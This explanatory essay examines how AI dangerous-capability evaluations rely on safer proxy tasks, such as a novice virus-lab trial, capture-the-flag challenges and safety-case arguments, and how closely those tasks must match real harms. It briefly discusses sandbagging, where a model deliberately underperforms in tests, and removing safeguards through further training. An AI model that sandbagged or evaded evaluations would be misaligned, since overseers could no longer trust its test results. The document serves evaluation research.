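# How closely AI evaluation tasks must match the harmful tasks they stand for

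## Why dangerous abilities are tested with substitute tasks

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do, as opposed to what it tends to do. Developers, government institutes and outside researchers run these tests on general-purpose AI models. Most of these are large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text and can answer questions, write code and carry out long jobs with software tools. Dangerous-capability evaluations test for abilities that could lead to severe harm, such as whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a power company's network, or could do such a thing by itself. Evaluators seldom test the harmful act itself. They set a safer task and use the result to draw conclusions about the harmful act. How reliable those conclusions are depends on how closely the safer task resembles the harmful one.

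The most direct way to test whether a model could help a novice produce a dangerous virus would be to recruit beginners, give half of them the model, and count how many make a working pathogen. Because nobody may run that experiment, researchers use safer tasks that require similar skills. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes one such study. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience came to a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 sessions of four hours each. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous answers) switched off. Participants worked on five tasks modelled on viral reverse genetics, the procedure for building a virus from its known genetic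 sequence: pipetting, keeping human cells alive, assembling DNA, producing a virus and measuring RNA. The virus was an adeno-associated virus, a common laboratory tool that is not known to make people ill, and it carried the gene for a green fluorescent protein.

Four of the 77 people with access to the models completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without. Hong and colleagues warn against reading too much into this result in either direction. The experimenters had stocked the laboratory, split the procedure into separate exercises and simplified the DNA work, so success did not show that a participant could set up a laboratory and complete a whole project. The low numbers do not establish that the models of mid-2025 could not help a novice make a pathogen. They also do not estimate the worst case, since a practised user with better tools might get more out of the same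 models.

In the usual terminology, the *target task* is the real harmful activity the evaluator wants to draw a conclusion about, in this case a novice producing a dangerous virus. The *proxy task* is what the model or participant actually attempts, in this case five bench exercises with a harmless virus.

### What hangs on the result

Evaluators run these tests to help developers decide whether to continue training or release a model. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the routine behind the large developers' safety plans. Evaluators list the ways a system could cause harm, design proxy tasks for them, and try to get the model to do those tasks. If the model succeeds, the developer might, for example, hold back the release or stop training until it has dealt with the risk. If the model fails, the developer concludes that it is safe to deploy.

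Developers tie safeguards to a capability threshold. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) defines a threshold as a level of capability at which access to the model would significantly enhance somebody's ability to cause severe harm, relative to existing tools. Below the threshold, the developer can argue that the model needs no special safeguards. Anthropic's post introducing its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) describes the company's original 2023 policy as a set of similar if-then commitments, under which the company should bring in stricter protection against misuse and theft if a model exceeded a given level of, for example, biological ability. Anthropic activated such protections for some of its models in May 2025.

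Laws have begun to rely on the same tests. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*). Article 51 covers which models fall into that class, and *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) notes that the article's indicators include benchmarks (standard test sets that yield a score). Developers who sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice must also submit a safety and security report before release, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. A misleading substitute task can therefore leave a dangerous model without safeguards, or put burdensome restrictions on a harmless one.

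### Why evaluators avoid the target task

The most obvious reason for using substitute tasks is that the real ones can be dangerous. A successful test of bioweapon production, for example, would produce a bioweapon. *Safety Cases* (2024), a paper on how developers might justify the claim that a system is safe, gives this danger as the reason for building safe proxy tasks.

Law and ethics would stop most such experiments anyway. The Biological Weapons Convention requires its member states to prohibit the development of these weapons, and breaking into a stranger's network is a crime in most countries. Some experiments would also need victims. For example, an evaluator measuring a model's skill at running a disinformation campaign on the public would have to deceive people who had not agreed to take part. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) lists disinformation,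 weapons and cyberattacks among the tasks that nobody can measure directly without clear ethical and security concerns. Even the harmless virus exercises went before an ethics board, and a panel of biosecurity, virology and national security experts had to authorise publication.

No evaluator can copy some settings, either. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, mentions classified networks, military systems and real crises. It adds that, after recent containment failures, safe tests *should not* reproduce these settings perfectly.

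Shah and colleagues say that cost, as well as ethics, may make an end-to-end test impossible. The virus trial needed a fully equipped laboratory and eight weeks of paid attendance from most participants, even though it tested only a simplified substitute. Time may be scarcer than money. Vaccaro and colleagues note that large studies with human participants can take months to plan, run and analyse, while developers improve their models from week to week. Two new models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, came out while Hong and colleagues' participants were still working in the laboratory.

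The last obstacle is that developers train models to decline harmful requests, so an evaluator who asks outright for help with a weapon may get a refusal. A refusal is evidence about the model's safeguards, but it reveals almost nothing about whether the model could have helped. A harmless proxy can avoid the refusal because nothing in it looks objectionable. Evaluators can also test a version of the model without safeguards, as Hong and colleagues did. Shah and colleagues favour such tests because anyone who stole a model could remove its safeguards with a little further training. Neither method fully addresses *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately does worse in a test than it could.

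These obstacles are greater in some fields than in others. A security researcher can lawfully attack a network they built and own, but no comparable arrangement exists for a pathogen. For that reason alone, a proxy task in biology usually has to differ more from the harmful task it stands for.

### The substitutes in use

The easiest proxy to run is a set of questions, either multiple-choice or open-ended with a human marking the answers. Shah and colleagues give the example of bioweapons. Nobody can watch an amateur try to build one with AI, but an evaluator can test whether the model helps somebody pass a multiple-choice exam on how to synthesise a pathogen. The evaluator has to assume that what a model can state correlates with what it can help people do.

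A more demanding proxy has the model perform a single step on the route to harm, usually with software tools. The usual example in computer security is the capture-the-flag challenge, in which the solver breaks into a prepared program to retrieve hidden text. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) draws on such challenges in its sketch of how a developer could argue that a model is incapable of serious cyberattacks.

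Evaluators can also keep all or most of the procedure and replace the part that does the damage. The fluorescent virus is a *harmless analogue* because making it involves real cell culture and DNA assembly, and only the product is innocuous. For attacks on computer systems, evaluators can use a simulated environment such as a cyber range, an imitation network built for practising attack and defence. Reuel and colleagues would like to see elaborate simulations for persuasion and biosecurity as well, and expect them to require significant investment.

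Finally, evaluators can have people attempt a task with the model's help and measure what they achieve. Shah and colleagues think these trials are most useful when other proxies leave it unclear how much a model would help a given kind of attacker. The trials still have the weaknesses of whichever task the experimenters choose. Hong and colleagues' study combines human participants with a harmless analogue.

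### Terms for the inference

To choose among these, an evaluator needs a *threat model*, which describes who could cause which harm, by what steps, and with what help from the AI system. A threat model might begin, "A person with no biology training, working alone, uses a chatbot to assemble a known virus from mail-order DNA." The evaluator can then look for the *bottleneck steps*, which most would-be attackers could not complete without help. If the person in the example can buy reagents easily but cannot keep cells alive, a test of shopping advice is of little use.

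*Uplift* is how much better people do at a task with the AI system than with the other tools they have. Vaccaro and colleagues propose to express it as a ratio,

U = (performance of people with the AI system) / (performance of people without it),

so that U = 1 means no help and U = 5 a fivefold improvement. If people without the system score zero and people with it succeed, the ratio goes to infinity, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a flag for a new capability that deserves the closest scrutiny. For the core tasks in the virus trial the completion rates were 5.2% and 6.6%, which gives a ratio of 0.79. So few people finished that the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with models that were a considerable hindrance and with models that more than doubled the success rate.

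*Elicitation* is evaluators' effort to get a model's best performance through better prompts, added tools or further training. Shah and colleagues cite work by Glazunov and Brand, who raised scores on a set of cybersecurity tests up to twentyfold, partly by giving the model tools and letting it reason step by step. A low score may therefore mean that the model is weak or that the evaluators did too little elicitation. Shah and colleagues say it is "an open question" how much effort is enough.

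Three further terms come from psychology and educational testing. *Construct validity* is whether a test measures the ability it is said to measure. A model may do well on virology questions because it could guide someone through an experiment, or because it has absorbed many textbooks. *External validity* is whether a result holds outside the conditions of the test, for instance whether people who succeed in a stocked laboratory would also succeed in a garage. *Predictive validity* is how well a test score predicts a separately measured outcome. One could check it for a question set by testing whether models with higher scores also help novices more in the laboratory.

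Salaudeen and colleagues stress that these are properties of a claim as much as of a test. If a system solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the claim that it can also solve textbook linear algebra needs little further support, but the claim that it reasons like a human expert needs a great deal. The further a claim goes beyond what was measured, the stronger the evidence has to be. Claims about weapons are hard to support because the most direct evidence would be a record of how proxy scores compare with results on the target task, and nobody can compile one for the most harmful tasks. In practice, evaluators can mostly check a proxy only against other proxies.

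### Two unsettled questions

Substitute tasks for the same dangerous ability can give different results. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. It compares this with the laboratory virus trial, which found no significant effect on completing the work. The comparison is rough because the studies differ in more than their tasks. Still, whether an evaluator reported a large uplift or no detectable one would have depended on which test they used.

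How close must a proxy be to its target for the result to be informative? As a working definition, *closeness* is the degree to which a proxy resembles its target in the respects that decide whether success on one predicts success on the other. This definition does not settle which respects those are. The virus exercises, for example, involve the same pipetting and cell culture as the target task but leave out obtaining the materials. To judge whether the exercises are close or distant, we would need to know how much each of these steps matters.

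Specialists acknowledge the gap between substitute tasks and the harmful tasks they stand for. Shah and colleagues describe their proxies as tasks "that we believe are closely correlated" with the abilities needed for severe harm, but their account of capability evaluations gives no figure for the correlation and no way to estimate it. The harmful ability itself is also often poorly defined. Shah and colleagues concede that an enormous amount of threat modelling is needed before anyone can design a test for a threshold such as "can help an amateur build a bioweapon" in a way that "meaningfully" adds to the harm the amateur could do.

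Reuel and colleagues list both construct validity and *ecological validity* (whether results carry over to settings outside the test, roughly what external validity means here) as open problems. They add that nobody knows how to determine the rigour a high-stakes evaluation needs, which is close to the question of how well a substitute task must match the real one. Barnett and Thiergart count "proxy task validity" among the assumptions that developers should have to state and defend. They think it can be defended in principle for misuse by people, provided that evaluators understand the routes to harm as well as the attackers do, but they see no clear way to justify it for AI systems acting on their own.

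The wider literature on AI testing gives little reason to think that anyone has already established how closely a substitute task must match the harmful one. In *Measuring what matters*, Bean, Hafner and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that only about half offered any justification that they measure what they should. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and described how validity declines as one proxy is used to stand in for another. For example, halving a model's toxicity score need not halve the harm it does. Most of these benchmarks have nothing to do with weapons, so the reviews are evidence about the field's general habits rather than about any particular dangerous-capability test.

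Anthropic wrote in a February 2026 post that the science of evaluation cannot yet give definitive answers, and that biology has become a "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most of the quick tests, so the company can no longer use those tests to argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them is not strong evidence that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported the virus trial in the hope of better evidence but still found the results ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time the study was done.

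## How a test score becomes a claim about harm

A score on a set of hacking puzzles measures only how well a model solves those puzzles. To conclude that the model is safe to release, a developer needs a series of further claims, which usually go unstated. *Safety case template for frontier AI*, by Arthur Goemans and colleagues, spells them out for cyberattacks. A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptable, like those engineers write for nuclear plants and railways. The paper's safety case is an *inability argument*, in which the developer tries to show that the system could not do the harm even without safeguards. UK AISI, the British government institute that helped write the paper, says in its summary, *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, that evaluators implicitly make this argument whenever they use capability evaluations to show that a system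 is safe.

### From the overall claim to the score

The argument starts with a claim that nobody can check directly and ends with one that can be settled by reading a test log. Each claim below helps support the broader claim before it.

1. *Overall claim.* Deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk.
2. *Threat model* (Goemans and colleagues write "risk model"). The system does not raise a particular attacker to a higher level of skill against a particular target. In their example the attacker is a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst with up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend. The system must not help this person find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure as well as somebody with one to three years' experience in cybersecurity.
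3. *Proxy tasks.* The system does not beat a set score on two suites of capture-the-flag challenges, one on finding vulnerabilities and the other on exploiting them.
4. *Test conditions.* It stays below that score in every relevant set-up, which might include working alone, working with hints from an evaluator, or assisting human participants.
5. *Result.* It did stay below that score when the evaluators ran the tests, and they had made a proper effort to get its best performance.

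The overall claim also covers kinds of attack that nobody has seen yet. Evaluators cannot write a proxy for an attack they have not thought of, so Goemans and colleagues rely on monitoring after release and a plan for taking the system offline. They point out that harm could happen before monitoring detects it, and that developers have strong incentives not to switch off a product. Even a perfect set of proxy tasks would therefore support only part of the overall claim.

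### The substitution step

Some steps in the argument break a claim into parts, as when the developer divides cyber risk into a list of threat models. The step from threat model to proxy task is a *substitution*, in which the developer replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about something similar. "The system is bad at discovering vulnerabilities" becomes "the system fails these vulnerability-discovery challenges". Evaluators can check the claim about the challenges, but it supports the claim about real vulnerabilities only if a *side-claim* holds, that the tasks and test conditions are representative of real-world scenarios. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies a method of assessing confidence to the same template and describes substitution as the step that converts "something measured" into "something useful".

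If the test does not represent real use, the score can be accurate and the conclusion about harm still does not follow, and running more of the same tests does not help. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives a short mathematical version of the problem. Let Q be the distribution of inputs in the test and P the distribution of inputs in real use. If a system produces no harm on a large sample from Q, the evaluator can put an upper bound on its average rate of harm under Q. This gives no upper bound under P, because the harmful inputs may be ones that the test almost never samples but real users enter constantly. To draw a conclusion about P, the evaluator also has to assume that the test is representative of real use.

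Goemans and colleagues treat each claim in their safety case as true or false and leave assigning probabilities to future work. Barrett and colleagues assigned probabilities to a small fragment of the case with seven components, all of which had to hold. To be 95% confident in the fragment, a developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each component, since 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95. The calculation assumes that the components are independent, and the method's inventors put little weight on the absolute figures. Still, a full safety case has many more than seven components, and it is hard to see how anyone could be 99.3% sure that a set of puzzles represents an attack on a power grid.

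### Judging the tasks and the pass mark

Goemans and colleagues consider the proxy tasks and their thresholds adequate if a system's failure to beat the threshold in either suite implies that the threat model is of no concern. They then judge the choice of tasks and the thresholds separately.

The tasks are adequate if performance on them strongly indicates whether the system could help the non-expert in a realistic setting. A developer can argue either that the tasks resemble the steps of the real attack or that they predict success at those steps for some other reason.

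The pass mark is adequate if systems on either side of it differ in how useful they would be to an attacker. Suppose the challenges copied real vulnerabilities perfectly and the system solved 30% of them. If people with one to three years' experience solve 25% with only a search engine, the system may well be able to lift a non-expert to their level. If they solve 70%, it probably cannot. An evaluator who has not measured how these people perform cannot interpret the score, however realistic the test is. Goemans and colleagues would ideally get these baselines from experiments, but they admit that volunteers may lack the motivation and practical constraints of real attackers. They also worry that a developer keen to release a model could pick tasks the model does badly on, so they suggest outside review of the selection.

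Developers cannot test every combination of attacker, method and target. Goemans and colleagues ask them to test at least the "easiest" threat models, those that require the least sophisticated capabilities that could still cause harm. They reason that a system that cannot enable these is unlikely to enable anything worse. This saves much work, but it assumes that tasks which are harder for people are also harder for AI systems. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) give a reason to doubt this in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. A language model also trained on genomic data might spot biological threats that people miss. Such a system could fail the easiest scenario and still be dangerous in one that evaluators chose not to test.

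### Ruling out and ruling in

The template's adequacy test applies only to *ruling out*, which means concluding from a failed test that a system lacks a dangerous ability. *Ruling in* means concluding from a passed test that the system has the ability. In a 2025 call for proposals, Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, asked for tests that could also rule in, because it thought the existing ones inadequate. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, asks people who design tasks for it to ideally meet one of two criteria: "it's scary if an agent succeeds" or "it's comforting if an agent fails".

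The two halves of METR's criterion require a test to match the harmful task in different ways. A system's failure is comforting if every dangerous system would pass the test. A test meant to show that a system is not dangerous can therefore omit most of the harmful task, as long as the part it keeps is necessary to that task and no harder than in reality. A system's success is scary if only a dangerous system would pass, so a test meant to show that a system is dangerous has to include every serious obstacle in the harmful task, or others at least as hard.

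A departure from reality can therefore weaken the evidence from success without weakening the evidence from failure, or the reverse. The stocked laboratory in the virus trial made success weaker evidence of danger, but it made failure, if anything, more reassuring. Taking away internet access makes the work harder, so success is more alarming and failure less reassuring. Calling a test "unrealistic" is of little use unless the critic also says whether the test is easier or harder than the real task.

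In *Dangerous capability tests should be harder*, Luca Righetti (2024) complains that with nearly all existing tests, a model that fails is probably safe, but one that passes may or may not be dangerous. He describes progressively harder biology tests, from factual questions through troubleshooting failed experiments to coaching beginners at the bench. A sceptic can object to each that it leaves out some obstacle. His hypothetical "gold standard" would remove most of these objections. Non-experts would get $50,000, three months and a garage-style laboratory, and half of them would have an AI mentor. They would have to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish, including finding the protocol, buying the equipment and getting past suppliers' checks on customers. Righetti doesn't set a pass mark even for this test, and asks whether a 5% success rate would be frightening enough to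 justify drastic action or whether it would take 50%.

An invented example shows how much the two purposes can diverge. Suppose that, before any test, evaluators put the probability that a system is capable of the harmful task at 20%. Let *a* be the share of capable systems that would pass the proxy, and *b* the share of incapable systems that would pass it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

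P(capable, given a pass) = 0.2*a* / (0.2*a* + 0.8*b*)

P(capable, given a failure) = 0.2(1 − *a*) / (0.2(1 − *a*) + 0.8(1 − *b*)).

| Proxy task | Capable systems that pass (*a*) | Incapable systems that pass (*b*) | Probability of capability after a pass | Probability of capability after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy necessary step | 95% | 50% | 32% | 2% |
| Hard full rehearsal | 40% | 2% | 83% | 13% |
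| Hard necessary step | 95% | 10% | 70% | 1% |

The easy step might be a quiz on laboratory methods. Nearly every capable system passes, so a failure cuts the probability that a system is capable from 20% to about 2%. Half of the incapable systems also pass, so a pass raises it only to 32%. The full rehearsal is long, and one mistake can make even a capable system fail. A pass therefore raises the probability to 83%, but a failure lowers it only to 13%. The rehearsal resembles the harmful task much more closely than the quiz does, but it is worse at ruling out capability.

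Testing a hard step that the harmful task requires is informative whether the system passes or fails. Open Philanthropy says that, all else equal, it prefers tasks that test such bottleneck steps. But the evaluator has to know that the step is necessary for an attacker who has AI help, and that few systems incapable of the harmful task can do the step.

Running both the easy-step test and the rehearsal does not always show whether a system is capable. Suppose the rehearsal includes the easy step, so every system that passes the rehearsal also passes the step. Then 55% of capable systems and 48% of incapable ones pass the step but fail the rehearsal. An evaluator who sees this result would put the probability that the system is capable at 22%, almost the same as before the tests. Anthropic's "zone of ambiguity" in biology is a similar case.

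In practice, evaluators do not know *a* and *b*. Kaur argues that nobody can weigh a failed test without them, because its strength as evidence depends on the ratio (1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*). The ratio is 0.1 for the easy step and 0.61 for the rehearsal, and a ratio of 1 would mean no evidence. To estimate *a*, Kaur recommends running the same test on a model known to have the ability, called a *positive control*, and recording how often it passes. Kaur says developers routinely build such models but almost never report the pass rate. Kaur concedes that evaluators must assume the control is a valid proxy, and that *b* is even harder to estimate.

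### Whether failure can set an upper bound

Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think that for many purposes present methods cannot rule out dangerous capabilities. They argue that when a system completes a task, we know it can do at least that much, but when it fails, there is no principled way to tell whether elicitation was adequate. As an example, they cite Glazunov and Brand, who took GPT-4 Turbo from exploiting 5% of the buffer-overflow vulnerabilities (a common kind of memory error) in one benchmark to 71% on a single attempt and 100% over several. Barnett and Thiergart add that a system that narrowly fails every component of a dangerous task might pick up what it lacks from material in its prompt.

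Success on a proxy task sets a lower bound only on the system's ability to do that task. Barnett and Thiergart say it is unclear how much of an ability shown in one context carries over to another, so an evaluator who wants to show that a system has a dangerous ability still has to justify using the proxy in place of the harmful task.

In the invented example, poor elicitation lowers *a*. If clumsy prompting means that only 70% of capable systems pass the easy step, and nothing else changes, a system that fails has a 13% chance of being capable, up from 2%. The task resembles the target as closely as before, but it has lost most of its value for ruling out the capability.

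*Safety Cases* offers a reply that treats upper bounds as a matter of degree. The developer picks proxy tasks that any system capable of the harmful plan could also do. Experts then complete the tasks, and the developer trains the system on their demonstrations to help bring out any hidden ability. Finally, the developer looks for a *margin of safety* by testing easier versions of the tasks. If the system fails even these, only a very large improvement in prompting or tools would matter later. The paper's example of a system unlikely to cause a catastrophe is GPT-2, a language model from 2019. I assume few people would insist on an exhaustive search for better prompts before agreeing.

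Barnett and Thiergart concede much of this for misuse by people, since evaluators then only need to find more of a model's abilities than attackers could. Evaluators may have advantages over attackers, such as a version of the model without safety training and permission to train it further. Goemans and colleagues likewise tie the required effort to the attacker, so a threat model involving an amateur requires less elicitation than one involving a state. Under METR's guidelines (2024), evaluators make a basic effort and then examine the remaining failures to estimate what a moderate further effort would achieve. All of this depends on keeping the model's weights (the numbers that make it up) away from attackers, who could otherwise do the same training themselves. It also offers little help with an AI system acting on its own, which might use abilities that no evaluator had found.

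For misuse, the dispute is mostly about whether evaluators bring out models' abilities well enough in practice. Barnett and Thiergart think it "extremely likely" that current evaluations miss important routes to harm or fail to bring out what models can do. *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, an online essay, argues that only OpenAI had committed to testing versions specially trained for a dangerous task, and that there was limited evidence it had followed through. *Safety Cases* grants that researchers do not understand well when training on demonstrations reliably brings out an ability. Such training may fail, for instance, if the model could do the task by a method the human experts never demonstrated.

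The strength of a negative finding also depends on sample size. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treat a negative finding as a statistical test of whether a model's success rate is below a stated threshold. They conclude that several widely cited negative findings rest on too little data for the thresholds their policy claims imply. Kaur calculates that an evaluator who wants less than a 5% chance of wrongly clearing a system with a 1% success rate needs 299 independent attempts with no successes.

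A test of a necessary step can thus support an upper bound, but the support weakens as models improve. UK AISI says that confidence in an inability argument should fall as scores approach the threshold, because small doubts about the tasks, the pass mark and the elicitation begin to matter. Once a system passes the step, the test can no longer rule anything out. In Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, evaluations researcher Buck Shlegeris predicted that inability arguments would soon fail for similar reasons. The article also describes a shift towards testing whether countermeasures can contain a capable model. UK AISI expects arguments from safeguards to rest on some inability claims too, and evaluators would still need proxy tasks to test those.

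## In what respects a test can resemble the real task

A developer who concludes that a model is safe because it failed a hacking puzzle has to claim that the puzzle is like a real attack. The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in "Seven Strictures on Similarity" (1972) that such a claim means little until somebody names the respects in which the two things are alike. He points out that any two things have some property in common, so if one shared property made things similar, everything would be similar to everything else. Nor can similarity require sharing every property, because then no two things would be similar.

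Counting the properties a test shares with the real task doesn't show how closely they resemble each other. Goodman treats a property as a class of things, so being red means belonging to the class of red things. In a universe of *n* things, any two of them belong together to exactly 2^(*n*−2) classes, because each of the other *n* − 2 things can be either in or out. By this count, a hacking puzzle has as much in common with a teapot as with an attack on a power grid. Goodman also objects to counting only the important properties, because importance depends on who is comparing and why. He imagines three glasses, two with colourless liquids and one with a bright red liquid. The colourless liquids are water and hydrochloric acid, and the red one is water with vegetable dye. The two colourless liquids look alike, but a thirsty person has good reason to group the two glasses of water together.

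Goodman makes the same point about scientific experiments. Whether two trials count as repetitions of one experiment depends on the theory under test, so a researcher needs at least part of the theory before making the comparison. For an evaluator, that theory is the threat model. A puzzle about a flaw in an imaginary pizza shop's website may closely resemble the real attack if most would-be attackers fail because they cannot find flaws in unfamiliar code, but it bears little resemblance if they fail because defenders catch them.

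Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993), in *Respects for Similarity*, quote Goodman's remark that "is similar to" is "little more than a blank to be filled". They take the criticism seriously but think the notion of similarity can survive it, partly because comparing two things helps determine which respects are relevant. They also note that people agree fairly well when they rate similarity, but acknowledge a critic could reply that participants and experimenters simply find the same features natural. For the same reason, an evaluator should not be much reassured when the security experts on a panel all call a test realistic, since they could share a blind spot.

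### Why a small test can seem close

Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, gives a formula for how people judge likeness. Let A be the set of features of an object *a*, and B the set of features of *b*. The similarity of *a* to *b* is then

S(*a*, *b*) = θf(A ∩ B) − αf(A − B) − βf(B − A).

The three terms cover the features that both objects have, those that only *a* has and those that only *b* has. The function f measures how prominent the features are, and θ, α and β are weights that depend on the task. When people ask how similar *a* is to *b*, Tversky expects them to focus on *a*, which makes α larger than β. The similarity of *a* to *b* can then differ from the similarity of *b* to *a*.

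His experiments support this. Of 69 students, 66 preferred the phrase "North Korea is similar to Red China" to its reverse. In another experiment, 32 people saw pairs of letters for about a millisecond each and had to say whether the two letters were the same. They wrongly said yes 17.1% of the time when the standard contained the other letter, as E contains F, and 12.4% of the time when the other letter contained the standard.

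Tversky was not writing about AI tests, but a proxy task is often related to an attack roughly as F is to E. A hypothetical test might have four equally prominent features, all shared by an attack that has ten. With θ = 1, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, the similarity of the test to the attack is 4 − 0.2 × 6 = 2.8, while the similarity of the attack to the test is 4 − 0.8 × 6 = −0.8. An evaluator who asks how similar the test is to the attack will therefore tend to discount what the test leaves out. It may help to ask instead how similar the attack is to the test, especially when a model has passed, because a pass is alarming only if the test includes the serious obstacles.

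Two tasks can each resemble a third without resembling each other. In Tversky's Cold War example, Jamaica is similar to Cuba because they are neighbours, and Cuba is similar to Russia because of their politics, but Jamaica and Russia are not similar at all. Likewise, a virology exam may resemble a laboratory exercise in its subject, and the exercise may resemble weapons work in its handling of cells, but the exam may still have little in common with weapons work.

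The formula describes how people judge similarity, but it gives no reason to think that the features they notice predict success. *On the similarity of features*, a critique of Tversky's model, adds that people pick out features by judging similarity, so nobody can define the features in advance and without a context. An evaluator therefore needs other evidence about which features affect performance.

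### Surface resemblance and shared demands

Medin and colleagues describe a study in which novices sorted physics problems by their superficial features, while experts sorted them by the principles needed to solve them. Evaluators can make the novices' mistake when they judge proxy tasks, because a test that looks innocuous can require far more of what a criminal needs than one that looks like a crime.

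METR's *Desiderata*, its guide to designing test tasks, lists unsuitable tasks with suggested replacements. Three of these replacements show how much of the original task a substitute can keep or lose.

| Original task | Problem | Substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Undo the training that makes a model refuse illegal tasks, so that it can be used for crime | A safety-trained model will probably refuse | Undo the training that makes a model refuse to talk about mathematics, so that it can complete a basic maths test |
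| Exploit a flaw in a live website | Unethical and illegal | Find and fix a flaw in a website running on the test machine |
| Persuade someone playing a cybercrime victim to send Bitcoin | Someone has to play the victim in every run | Build a phishing site that looks like a real cryptocurrency exchange |

The mathematics task looks almost nothing like crime, but it requires much the same engineering. In both versions the system has to retrain a model until it no longer refuses certain requests, without badly damaging the model's other abilities. The main doubt is that a refusal to discuss mathematics may be easier to remove than a refusal to help criminals, in which case the test overstates the danger.

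The website task keeps less of the real attack. Both versions require the system to find the flaw, but an attacker must then write a working exploit, whereas the system being tested must repair the flaw. The phishing task keeps the appearance of fraud but leaves out the persuasion. A model that builds convincing web pages would do well on it even if it couldn't talk anyone into paying, and a persuasive model that designs poorly would do badly. METR made this substitution for practical reasons, and says it is unlikely to accept persuasion tasks because they are so hard to score objectively.

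The psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth argued in 1901 that practice at one task improves performance on another only to the extent that the two share "identical elements". People they trained to estimate the areas of rectangles improved less when the sizes or shapes changed. On this view, an evaluator should ask which elements of the harmful task the test contains, and can ignore how harmful the test looks. However, this evidence comes from people, and two tasks that require the same skill in a person may not do so in a language model.

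In 1968 the industrial psychologists Paul Wernimont and John Campbell distinguished between signs and samples in tests for job applicants. A sample is a piece of the work itself, such as a typing test for a typist, while a sign is something that is thought to predict good performance, such as a personality score. They urged employers to rely more on samples. A quiz about viruses is a sign of laboratory skill, while a practical exercise in the lab is a sample of it.

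METR's tasks are samples of ordinary professional work, used as signs of danger. The organisation thinks that general ability in software, security and machine learning indicates the level of risk, even if the tasks don't match threat models one to one. It prefers "natural" tasks to ones elaborately constructed around a threat. Ideally, much of the difficulty comes from mundane trouble such as messy data, a broken Python installation or unhelpful search results. Egon Brunswik, a mid-twentieth-century psychologist, argued for something similar, which he called *representative design*. He wanted experimenters to sample situations from the environment as carefully as they sample people. A collection of elegant hacking puzzles may not meet that standard, because it may reflect what puzzle-setters enjoy rather than what real hacking involves.

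In a 2002 paper, the psychologists Susan Barnett and Stephen Ceci argued that researchers had made little progress in a century of dispute over whether learning transfers to distant situations because they had not specified what "distant" meant. They proposed nine dimensions, including the field of knowledge, the physical setting and the time that has passed. Tests of dangerous abilities need their own list of the mismatches that matter. A mismatch overstates the danger if it makes the test easier than the harmful task, and understates it if it makes the test harder.

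### One step or a whole chain

An evaluator who tests the steps of an attack separately still has to guess how well the model would carry out the whole attack. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) compared models' performance on whole tasks with the performance predicted from the separate steps. They used a harmless setting, a text-based world of wooden blocks.

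In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks were between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model could measure any of them as often as it liked, but each reading had a typical error of 10% of the block's height. The sensible method is to measure every block repeatedly and average the readings. In another task, the model knew the heights from the start and had to divide the blocks into two towers as nearly equal as possible. In a third, it also had to build the towers, and each action had a 20% chance of turning into a random one. The fourth task combined everything, including the noisy measurements.

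Everitt and colleagues also tested the subtasks separately, such as estimating the height of one block or building a specified pair of towers. They fed each model's errors on these subtasks into 10,000 simulated attempts at the whole task, which gave the score the model should have reached by using all its abilities. They compared that prediction with what the model achieved:

GD = (achieved score − random score) / (predicted score − random score).

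GD stands for goal-directedness, the paper's term for the tendency to use one's abilities in pursuit of a given goal. In a hypothetical case, random choices produce towers averaging 15 cm, the model's subtask errors predict an average of 18 cm, and its towers actually average 17 cm. GD is then 2/3. A value of 1 means that performance on the subtasks correctly predicted performance on the whole task.

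The study covered eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with 30 runs per task for each of three, four and five blocks. Several models reached a GD of about 1 when they only had to divide blocks of known height. On the two tasks that began with measuring, most models fell short of the prediction, though the shortfalls of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash were small enough that chance could explain them. All the models took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger job. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and then built a poor tower without doing so. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance on the tallest-tower task but left it far below the prediction.

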